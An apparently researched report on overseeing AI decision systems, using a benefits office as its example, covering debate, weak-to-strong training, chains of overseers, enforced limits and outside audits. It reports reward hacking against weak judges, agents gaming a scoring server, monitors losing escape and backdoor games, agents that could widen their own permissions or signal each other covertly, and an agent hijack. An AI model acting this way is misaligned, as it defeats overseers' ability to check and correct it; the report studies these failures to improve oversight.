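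The office should also be suspicious if its reviewer suddenly flags fewer cases. When the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, flagged cases drop from 1,152 a day to 992. A manager could easily conclude that the benefits software had improved, and move the caseworkers who do the audits to other work.

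## Can people supervise a checker more capable than they are?

The benefits office could audit its AI reviewer because a caseworker with six minutes and the file could usually tell whether a decision was wrong. Suppose the software also decides whether a rare illness will keep a claimant from working for the next year, using more medical knowledge than anyone in the office has. An AI reviewer can still check these decisions, but the caseworkers can't recognise its mistakes, so they don't know how good it is. A second AI could check the reviewer, but then somebody would have to check the second AI.

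*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into AI agents, connects this regress to the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who guards the guardians. The regress does little harm if each check is easier than the one before, because people can take over at the first check they can do. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested chains of critiques of critiques on people and AI models, and claims that judging can get easier at each level. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise more capable systems. The best-known methods are debate, weak-to-strong training and chains of overseers.

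### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI models to argue against each other. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

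In the benefits office, one model might argue for refusing the sick claimant because most patients recover within three months. The other might reply that this figure comes from a study of patients under thirty, and the claimant is 58. The caseworker couldn't have found this flaw herself, but she can check the claimant's date of birth and the ages in the study. The debate continues until neither model predicts that another statement would change her mind.

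Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. If a model reports the result of a million-step calculation, its opponent can ask for the value halfway through and say which half contains the mistake. They then split that half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check. A judge limited to quick ("polynomial-time") checks can settle only problems in the complexity class NP if she sees one answer with its supporting evidence. With optimal debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since people are less reliable than algorithms and real debaters don't play optimally.

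"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate between AI agents on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. But the agents couldn't falsify the pixels they showed, so the result may not apply to debates where they can make false statements, for example about a medical study.

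In later experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but not consistently when everyone had the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, stronger models solved programming and logic problems, and weaker models judged the solutions. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges checked less once the critic had spoken, summarising its objection instead of verifying it.

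Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but in this study a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. This suggests that the office could have one AI criticise each medical decision once and a caseworker check the criticism, provided that the critic is more capable than the caseworker and that she actually checks.

Debates between AIs seem to help people judge claims more accurately, though not enough to make them reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below the 50% expected from guessing partly because the researchers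 made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

Even after a debate, people chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

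Debaters can also win by persuasion alone. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, although a model trained to win debates would also keep the rhetoric that worked.

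*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Google model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. However, the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's statements. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments.

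Debate makes hard decisions easier to judge, but it does little to help people keep up with the number of decisions. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study had up to 600 words. At 200 words a minute, the office's twenty caseworkers could read 2,800 debates of that length a day, or 7% of its decisions. Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human verdict and having it judge most debates, while people judge a sample of the same debates for comparison. The office would then have another automated reviewer to audit, though perhaps one that is easier to audit, since judging a debate should take less ability than winning it.

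### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a supervisor who makes mistakes trains a stronger model, with the aim that the model will do better than the supervisor. The caseworkers could label several thousand past medical decisions as right or wrong, with some errors, and the office could train its AI reviewer on those labels. The reviewer might learn to copy the caseworkers' mistakes. But if its earlier training covered a lot of medicine, the labels may only need to show it what the task is.

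Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the stronger model on the correct answers to see how well it could possibly do. They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

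PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the caseworkers are right 80% of the time, and the reviewer would reach 96% with perfect labels but reaches 88% with theirs, it has closed half the gap and the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues typically got about this result on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. The PGR rose to nearly 0.8 when they encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident predictions. Results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

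In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher score. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. When Anthropic tried one of the copies' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production systems, it found no significant improvement.

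The agents reached 0.97 with feedback that an office with no answer key could not provide. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a score. The agents also tried to game the tests. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

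Two other studies suggest that success depends on which labels are used and on the strong model's earlier training. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that training only on the weak labels that seem trustworthy works almost as well as training on correct answers, for knowledge questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that models learned well from weak supervision in subjects that their earlier training had covered thoroughly, and failed in others. A model trained extensively on medicine may still have had little training on one country's benefit rules.

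Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the method may work less well with human supervisors. Models learn a lot about how people think, so a strong model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Today's models were also trained on many examples of people doing these tasks well, but no such examples exist for tasks that nobody can do.

### Chains of overseers

A person who can't supervise a very capable model might be able to supervise a slightly less capable one. That model could then supervise the next, and so on up to the one the office wants to use. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed an early version called iterated amplification, which builds up answers to hard problems from answers to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one form in which a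 person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the next model to imitate the pair. The person then works with the improved model, and together they inspect each new version. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a related chain, in which models that have learned human preferences help to train more capable ones.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such chains would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They then gave each model separate scores for the two roles using Elo, the rating system from chess. If d is the Guard's score minus the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

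1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A Guard 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's general capability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They theorize that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises steadily, and levels off once it plays about as well as possible. They used the rising part to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the final Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the first Guard's.

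| Game | What the Guard does | How skill changed with general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters' answers | The judge improved, the debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improved, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
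| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor improved, the escaping AI hardly did | 9.4% |

The researchers calculated these percentages without running the chains they describe. They played single games between pairs of models, fitted lines to the scores and worked out the result for the best number of steps. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest success rate, but it is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better.

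### Why a longer chain can be worse

Suppose the Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability, and each extra point of general capability adds one point to either side's score. With a 400-point capability gap, a single overseer is 100 points behind and succeeds about 36% of the time. If the office divides the gap into n equal steps, the Guard's lead at each step is

d = 300 − 400/n

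The chain works only if every step succeeds. If the steps are independent, the office multiplies their chances together.

| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Guard's lead (d) | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 133 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but each added step is another chance to fail. Here two steps are best, and four are worse than having no chain. If the Guard had no advantage at equal capability, one step would be best, with a 9% chance of success. If its advantage were 600 points, two steps would again be best, with an 83% chance. Engels and colleagues show that as the Guard's advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches the capability gap times ln(10)/400. For a 400-point gap this is 2.3, so under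 these assumptions a chain of ten overseers would never be best.

Real steps may not be independent. If the same weakness causes most failures, the steps will tend to succeed or fail together, and the two-step chain could work up to 64% of the time. If small flaws pass from each model to the next and build up, the chain will work less than 41% of the time. The office would also need a new chain whenever it replaced its reviewer with a more capable one. Even if each chain had a 99% chance of success, the chance of at least one failure in ten replacements would be about 10%.

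### What these experiments can't show a regulator

Almost all of these experiments use tasks with known answers. The detective stories have a culprit, the mathematics problems have solutions, and tests can show whether a program works. Researchers need known answers to score their methods, but the office most needs oversight in cases where it doesn't have the answer. If it refuses the sick claimant and she goes back to work, she may have recovered or she may have run out of money, so even a year later the office may not know whether the refusal was right.

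Kenton and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the correct answers only to measure the results, not to train the debaters. This shows that debate training can work without an answer key, at least in mathematics. But an office without a key can't learn from this result whether the training has worked in its own case. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that methods such as debate and amplification will carry over to questions that call for judgment. Splitting such a question produces parts that also need judgment, and existing methods can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

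A regulator could still test an office's method on cases where specialists know more than the staff. For example, doctors could agree on the right outcome for 500 old claims, and caseworkers could then judge AI debates about those claims without seeing the doctors' answers. Researchers call this design "sandwiching", because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. The test would show whether debate can bring caseworkers up to the doctors' level. But it couldn't show what happens when the AI knows more than the doctors. The doctors might also all share a mistake.

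*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes how to use experts' partial knowledge to estimate an AI system's accuracy when no single expert can give the full answer. For example, a heart specialist may be unable to name the claimant's illness but able to rule out heart disease. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and, for each claimant, a specialist correctly rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong diagnoses, a system that is wrong 10% of the time will give the excluded diagnosis in 2.5% of cases. The office can multiply the rate it observes by four to estimate the total error rate. This works for diagnoses but is harder to apply to forecasts of whether someone will be able to work.

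According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using such methods in production. A provider that relied on them for a high-risk system could show its regulator laboratory results, but no record of how the methods perform in ordinary use.

### Is judging a debate the review the law has in mind?

A caseworker who judges a debate about a particular refusal before the letter goes out can reasonably be said to be reviewing it. She can reverse the decision, and the debate helps her interpret the software's output, which Article 14 of the AI Act expects an overseer to be able to do. The article doesn't require her to be able to reach the decision by herself. Courts routinely choose between expert witnesses on questions no judge could have answered alone. The debate may also give her reasons she can explain to the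 claimant.

The main objection to debate is that the debaters choose what the caseworker sees. Under the GDPR guidance, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, but a debate is useful because it leaves most of the data out. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends first establishing what information a judgment needs and whether the system's own record can supply it. If the claimant's doctor has noticed something that never reached the file, neither debater will mention it. The caseworker's review is more convincing if she can also open the file, phone the doctor and reject both models' arguments. But this takes time, and soon she can check no more cases than before.

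Debates held during training are much harder to count as review. Irving and colleagues point out that the models don't need to debate after training, because the aim is to produce a system whose first answer is already honest. A model could also have judged most of the training debates, so no person may ever have considered a case like this claimant's. The human judges helped to build the software, so the decision on her claim would still be solely automated.

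Someone who certifies the first link of a chain is even further from the decision. She has examined a weaker model than the one that decides claims, and may be unable to tell whether the later links worked. Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use. Defenders of chains can reply that it doesn't demand a review of every decision, just as a lift inspector doesn't have to supervise every ride, but the inspector examines the lift that people will use. Certifying the first link could be useful evidence in the provider's assessment of the system, but the office would still need an overseer who understands the final model well enough to know when to stop it.

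*Law at the Speed of AI* suggests a way to depend less on the checker. A model that has learned from a responsible person's past decisions may block an action, narrow it or refer it for further approval, but only the person can approve it. In the benefits office, such a model could delay a refusal letter by mistake but couldn't send a wrong one. But a person would have to approve every refusal, and the office doesn't have enough reviewers to check them all properly.

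## Can people set limits in advance and let machines enforce them?

Machines can reliably enforce limits that they can check. Suppose the benefits office decides that its software may never send a refusal when the claimant's file contains no income document from the past three months. People only have to think about that rule once, and a few lines of ordinary code can then apply it to all 40,000 decisions a day. But nobody knows how to write code that applies the rule "refuse a claim only if the refusal is justified".

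Anticipatory oversight means setting a system's rules, limits and escalation conditions before it acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents need it because watching them isn't enough. There is little point in having an agent if a person must approve every action, and harm may already have happened if she only reviews the overall pattern afterwards. They would keep both kinds of review, but also have people decide in advance when someone must step in.

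### The secretary agent

Their main example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of items an hour. Before it starts, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which comes first if they conflict;
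- boundaries on what it may do, such as which files it may send and to whom;
- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duties to her students;
- escalation triggers, the conditions under which it must stop and ask her.

Suppose her first agenda doesn't mention students. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they lose out to journalists and collaborators who asked earlier. She notices this only when she reads the week's record. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times. Each recipient had a good reason to see it, but together the emails spread confidential work much further than she would accept.

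She then revises the agenda, perhaps by reserving two hours a week for students and requiring the agent to ask before it forwards a manuscript. The agent works under the new version, and she inspects the results again. Baum and colleagues don't expect her ever to finish revising it, because most reasons have exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator.

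She learned about both problems from the agent's mistakes, after they had affected other people. A student can usually wait a week for a meeting, but the office's next revision does little for a claimant who has lost her home.

The method also suits the research leader because she knows her own duties and can read a week's record herself. In a benefits office, legislators decide who is entitled to what, managers configure the software and caseworkers hear from claimants. Baum and colleagues say their account needs further work before it extends to institutions.

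### Four points of failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. In the benefits office, they might look like this:

- **Specification:** the people who write the limits leave something out. Nobody remembers that seasonal workers have unusual contracts.
- **Translation:** the system can't turn a sensible limit into something the software can follow. A manager orders extra care for families with young children, but the software has no record of children's ages.
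- **Compliance:** the software receives a limit and breaks it.
- **Inspection:** nobody compares the records with the limits, or the records are unreadable.

These failures can look the same from outside, because in each case the wrong people get refusal letters. The office can narrow down the cause by changing a limit in a test copy of the software. If decisions that should change stay the same, the fault is in translation or compliance, and rewriting the limit won't help.

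Written limits and regular inspections produce a lot of paperwork, which can create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that the process can turn into "oversight theatre". They argue that three features make this easier to spot, though they don't prevent it. A genuine agenda gives reasons, with their exceptions, while one written for show tends to be a flat checklist. A genuine inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The person in charge has to answer for harm even if all the paperwork is in order.

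This is a limited answer, because someone still has to read the records. An inspector could ask which limits the office changed in the past year and which cases led to the changes. An office that makes 40,000 decisions a day and has never changed a limit probably hasn't been reading its records.

Baum and colleagues also argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act. This seems right as long as the limits aren't the only oversight, because overseers must still be able to override individual decisions. It's unclear whether an office could "substantially modify" the system by writing its own agenda, and so take on the provider's duties.

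### What enforcement needs

A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions depends on the agent to follow it. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied agents that handled customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. When the rules were only in the instructions, the agents broke rules in 20% to 78% of tasks that ordinary code could have enforced. One airline agent could cancel a flight that had already taken off, because no code checked whether it had departed. Adding such checks removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns what went wrong and tries something safer.

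More capable models break fewer rules. On the customer-service tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and newer models may do even better. But a code check can prevent a particular action altogether if the check is correct and the agent can't get around it.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, which its digital ministry (MDDI) announced in January 2026, recommends the same approach. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as guidance for organisations. In the framework, IMDA prefers "deterministic" limits, which always give the same answer for the same input. An organisation should make a tool unavailable to an agent rather than tell the agent not to use it. The agent should have only the access it needs for its task, and users should not be able to give it more authority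 than they have. If the approval system fails, or the agent tries something that no policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

IMDA describes how the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 applies such limits to an agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or bank account numbers, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. IMDA gives no test results, and a cap on the total doesn't block a wrong payment that keeps the total under the cap.

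Agents must also be unable to change their own limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform on which agents may edit a user's project files freely but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite its own configuration to give itself new permissions. Even narrow permissions can allow more than they seem to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left each other messages by creating folders, which needed only minimal access.

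Wherever possible, the software should take steps that people can reverse, such as drafting a refusal letter and holding it overnight. If a step needs approval, only the work that depends on it has to wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the action with all its details and sends a request to the right person, while the agent works on other tasks. Once that person approves, the system resumes from the saved point.

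But circumstances may have changed by then. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of bank transfers that a person had approved on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. In all four tests, the transfer still went through after another payment had used up some of the money. The benefits software should therefore check again that no new payslip has arrived just before it sends an approved refusal.

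A "reject" button may not stop the action. Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the software went ahead after a person chose "reject". Three never checked the person's answer, and the fourth recorded the rejection as "Approved". The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so this isn't a general failure rate. But an office can easily run the same test on its own software.

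IMDA also recommends auditing the people who approve actions by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals suggest that a reviewer isn't reading the files. A slower reviewer who rarely objects may be seeing good decisions or missing bad ones, so the office still needs to test her with planted mistakes.

Escalation triggers, like an automated reviewer's settings, have to be set so that they don't flag more cases than staff can follow up. Suppose the office's triggers hold for review 400 refusals a day that could lead to eviction, 600 where the claimant's income is close to the cut-off and 900 where it has recently changed. If these groups don't overlap, that makes 1,900 cases a day, 500 more than the twenty reviewers can check.

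*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have shown they are reliable. This would free up reviewers, but even a large random sample with no errors can't rule out rare failures.

### Trading, aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in several fields already require automatic safety checks where people would be too slow. Stock traders' computers, for example, send orders much faster than anyone could approve them. The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits set in advance, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker sets the thresholds and must generally keep control of the checks,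 so a customer can't loosen them to trade faster. People review the checks regularly, and the broker's chief executive certifies them every year.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are similar. Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of their orders, and must be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Staff monitor trading in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds. A firm may send an order that a control has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it.

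On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had set a position limit for the account that received the resulting trades, but hadn't linked the account to automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was a translation failure, because Knight had chosen a limit but its system had no means of acting on it.

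Airliners have equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and, if two are about to come dangerously close, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually carry out these instructions themselves. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend, and then their equipment told them to climb. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their equipment and also descended. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

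International rules now make clear that pilots must follow the equipment's instructions even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. Controllers still keep aircraft apart in ordinary traffic, and the equipment is a last resort. Aviation authorities approve its design and the logic that triggers its warnings, so an airline can't choose its own safe distance.

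The benefits office also needs to decide in advance what happens when a caseworker and a code check disagree. If a caseworker approves a refusal and the check blocks it because the income document is out of date, the block should probably stand until someone finds a newer document. A caseworker should be able to stop a refusal even if it has passed every check.

Nuclear reactors can become dangerous before operators have worked out what is happening, so US regulations require a protection system that starts automatically. It measures things such as temperature, pressure and reactor power, and shuts the reactor down if any of them crosses a set level. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand, and they manage the plant afterwards. The company that runs the plant calculates the levels, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve them as part of the plant's licence. They must leave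 enough margin for the automatic response to work before the reactor reaches its safety limit.

Human intervention can also defeat an automatic safeguard. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the reactor's state and reduced the flow, and part of the core melted. An override is useful only if the operator's judgment is more reliable than the machine's automatic response.

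Aviation and nuclear regulators approve the limits directly, while trading firms mostly set their own under the regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, the benefits office would probably be more like the trading firms, because the Act requires suitable oversight measures but not outside approval of each limit.

### Which limits can an office write down?

Instruments can measure price, distance and temperature, and experts can usually agree on what level is too dangerous. When the limit is reached, a machine can respond fairly safely, such as by rejecting an order or shutting down a reactor. A benefits office often has no way to measure whether a refusal is justified and no similarly safe response, because holding a refusal letter can leave the claimant without money while she waits. Paying her in the meantime would be safer for her, but the office may have no legal power to do that.

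Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from their three test settings and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. These included 17 of the 18 requirements for the in-car assistant, 42 of the 51 for customer service and 34 of the 57 for medical records. Almost all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

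These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that code could do 74% of an overseer's job, because they count every rule equally and the remaining quarter may include the most important ones. AI models wrote the medical rules, so real hospitals may need different ones. Hong and colleagues could use only test sets with rules precise enough to verify. Of the 80 sets of safety and security tests they reviewed, 85% gave agents either no rules or only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

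Making a vague rule precise can also change its meaning. One of the customer-service rules forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The code could enforce this perfectly, but it would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back".

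The benefits office would face the same problem with a rule against penalising claimants who miss an appointment for a good reason. It could list acceptable reasons, such as a hospital stay or a funeral, and have code check for the right document. But a claimant whose child fell ill that morning would have a good reason and no document. If the office adds "or any similar reason", somebody has to judge what counts as similar. Baum and colleagues want an agenda to keep this openness, and say that reducing it to a closed list of rules would be a failure. IMDA's preference for fixed limits therefore suits an agenda's boundaries better than its considerations. IMDA accepts that AI models may be better at enforcing limits that are hard to define, but those models have the same error rates as any other automated reviewer.

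Code can count decisions even when it can't judge whether they are right. Suppose 2,000 seasonal workers apply each day and the software normally refuses 400 of them. If their claims are independent, the daily number of refusals typically varies by only about 18. The office could set a limit of 500 and hold all refusals to seasonal workers on any day that exceeds it. If a faulty update adds 200 wrong refusals, as in the earlier sampling example, the total rises to about 600 and the letters are held that night. The random sample probably wouldn't have triggered its alarm. A caseworker who then read 20 of the held letters would expect about seven to be wrong, enough to see that they had the same cause.

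This works only if somebody thought to count seasonal workers separately. It also can't show whether the usual 400 refusals are fair. The office could set a maximum difference between the refusal rates of two groups, but one group may have a larger share of applicants who don't qualify, and both groups can have wrong refusals even when their rates are equal. Such a limit is useful for deciding when to call people in, as long as they don't treat a day without an alarm as proof that the refusals were fair.

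Under the GDPR, a refusal that stays within the limits is still a solely automated decision if no person considered it, even if people spent months writing the limits.

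## Can the check be handed to an outside body?

An outside body can test whether the benefits office's software and safeguards work. It may have more expertise than the office and less reason to hope for a good result. But it would normally examine the system or the organisation that runs it rather than the 40,000 daily decisions, so a claimant can't learn from a favourable audit whether the software misread her payslip.

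The AI Act wouldn't require the office or its software supplier to hire such a body. For most uses on the Annex III list, including eligibility for benefits, providers assess their own compliance. Independent certification bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need their approval, such as many medical devices.

### Four kinds of outside check

Some bodies test a system around the time of its release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests OpenAI's products under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and later found two security flaws in it. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking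 the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

An auditor can also return at fixed intervals, as Illinois will require for the largest AI developers from 2028. Or it can work inside the company and follow its systems as they change, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic.

Finally, an outside body can test an automated reviewer and certify it. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses but didn't issue a certificate. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company sells AI audits, describes a new commercial scheme that certifies AI agents and retests them every quarter.

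| Check | Who appoints and pays | What the body may see | What it can stop | How often it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI | A government body, by agreement with the company | The product, sometimes before release | Nothing | Mostly around releases |
| Annual audit in Illinois | The company chooses and pays | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules | Nothing, though the state can seek fines | Once a year |
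| METR's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | Most internal systems | Nothing, though it can publish its findings | Continuously |
| Commercial certification | The company that wants the certificate | The company's controls and the agent's behaviour in tests | It can withhold the certificate | Every quarter, in the scheme Desai describes |

Withholding a certificate stops a system only if the law or the customers insist on one.

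Certification would probably help the benefits office most. A certifier could measure a reviewer's 10% miss rate to within three percentage points by planting about 400 mistakes, and all the offices that use the same reviewer could share the cost. But the result would hold only for claims like those in the test. If the test included no claims from seasonal workers, the reviewer could pass and still miss most of the mistakes in those claims, so the office would still have to run its own tests.

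None of these bodies could hold back a particular refusal letter or listen to the claimant. Other outside bodies do review individual decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, users can take a platform's decision to a certified dispute settlement body, though its ruling doesn't bind the platform. Such bodies see only cases people bring to them, so they miss mistakes that nobody challenges.

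### Regulatory markets and California's two laws

In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short of the required results.

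Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, and the government can prevent this only if it can measure the results itself. This may be easy for accidents, but to learn how many benefit refusals are wrong, the government would need properly checked samples from every office.

An early version of California's SB 813 was close to this idea. It would have let private bodies certify AI systems and might have protected the developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later draft would have set up a state commission to write standards for auditors, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither scheme.

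The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These must have technical expertise and be free from the control of the companies they assess. They may charge those companies market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. The agency must also decide how to suspend organisations that fail to meet its standards.

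However, no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and gives 1 January as its effective date, so California has not approved anyone yet.

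A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign to an audit anyone who worked on the audited matter for the company in the past 12 months. The final law bars auditors from taking a job with the company only while the audit is under way. An earlier version would have extended the ban to a year after the audit.

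Auditors must report what they didn't assess and what evidence they couldn't get. This would help keep readers from mistaking a narrow audit for a general endorsement, but the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

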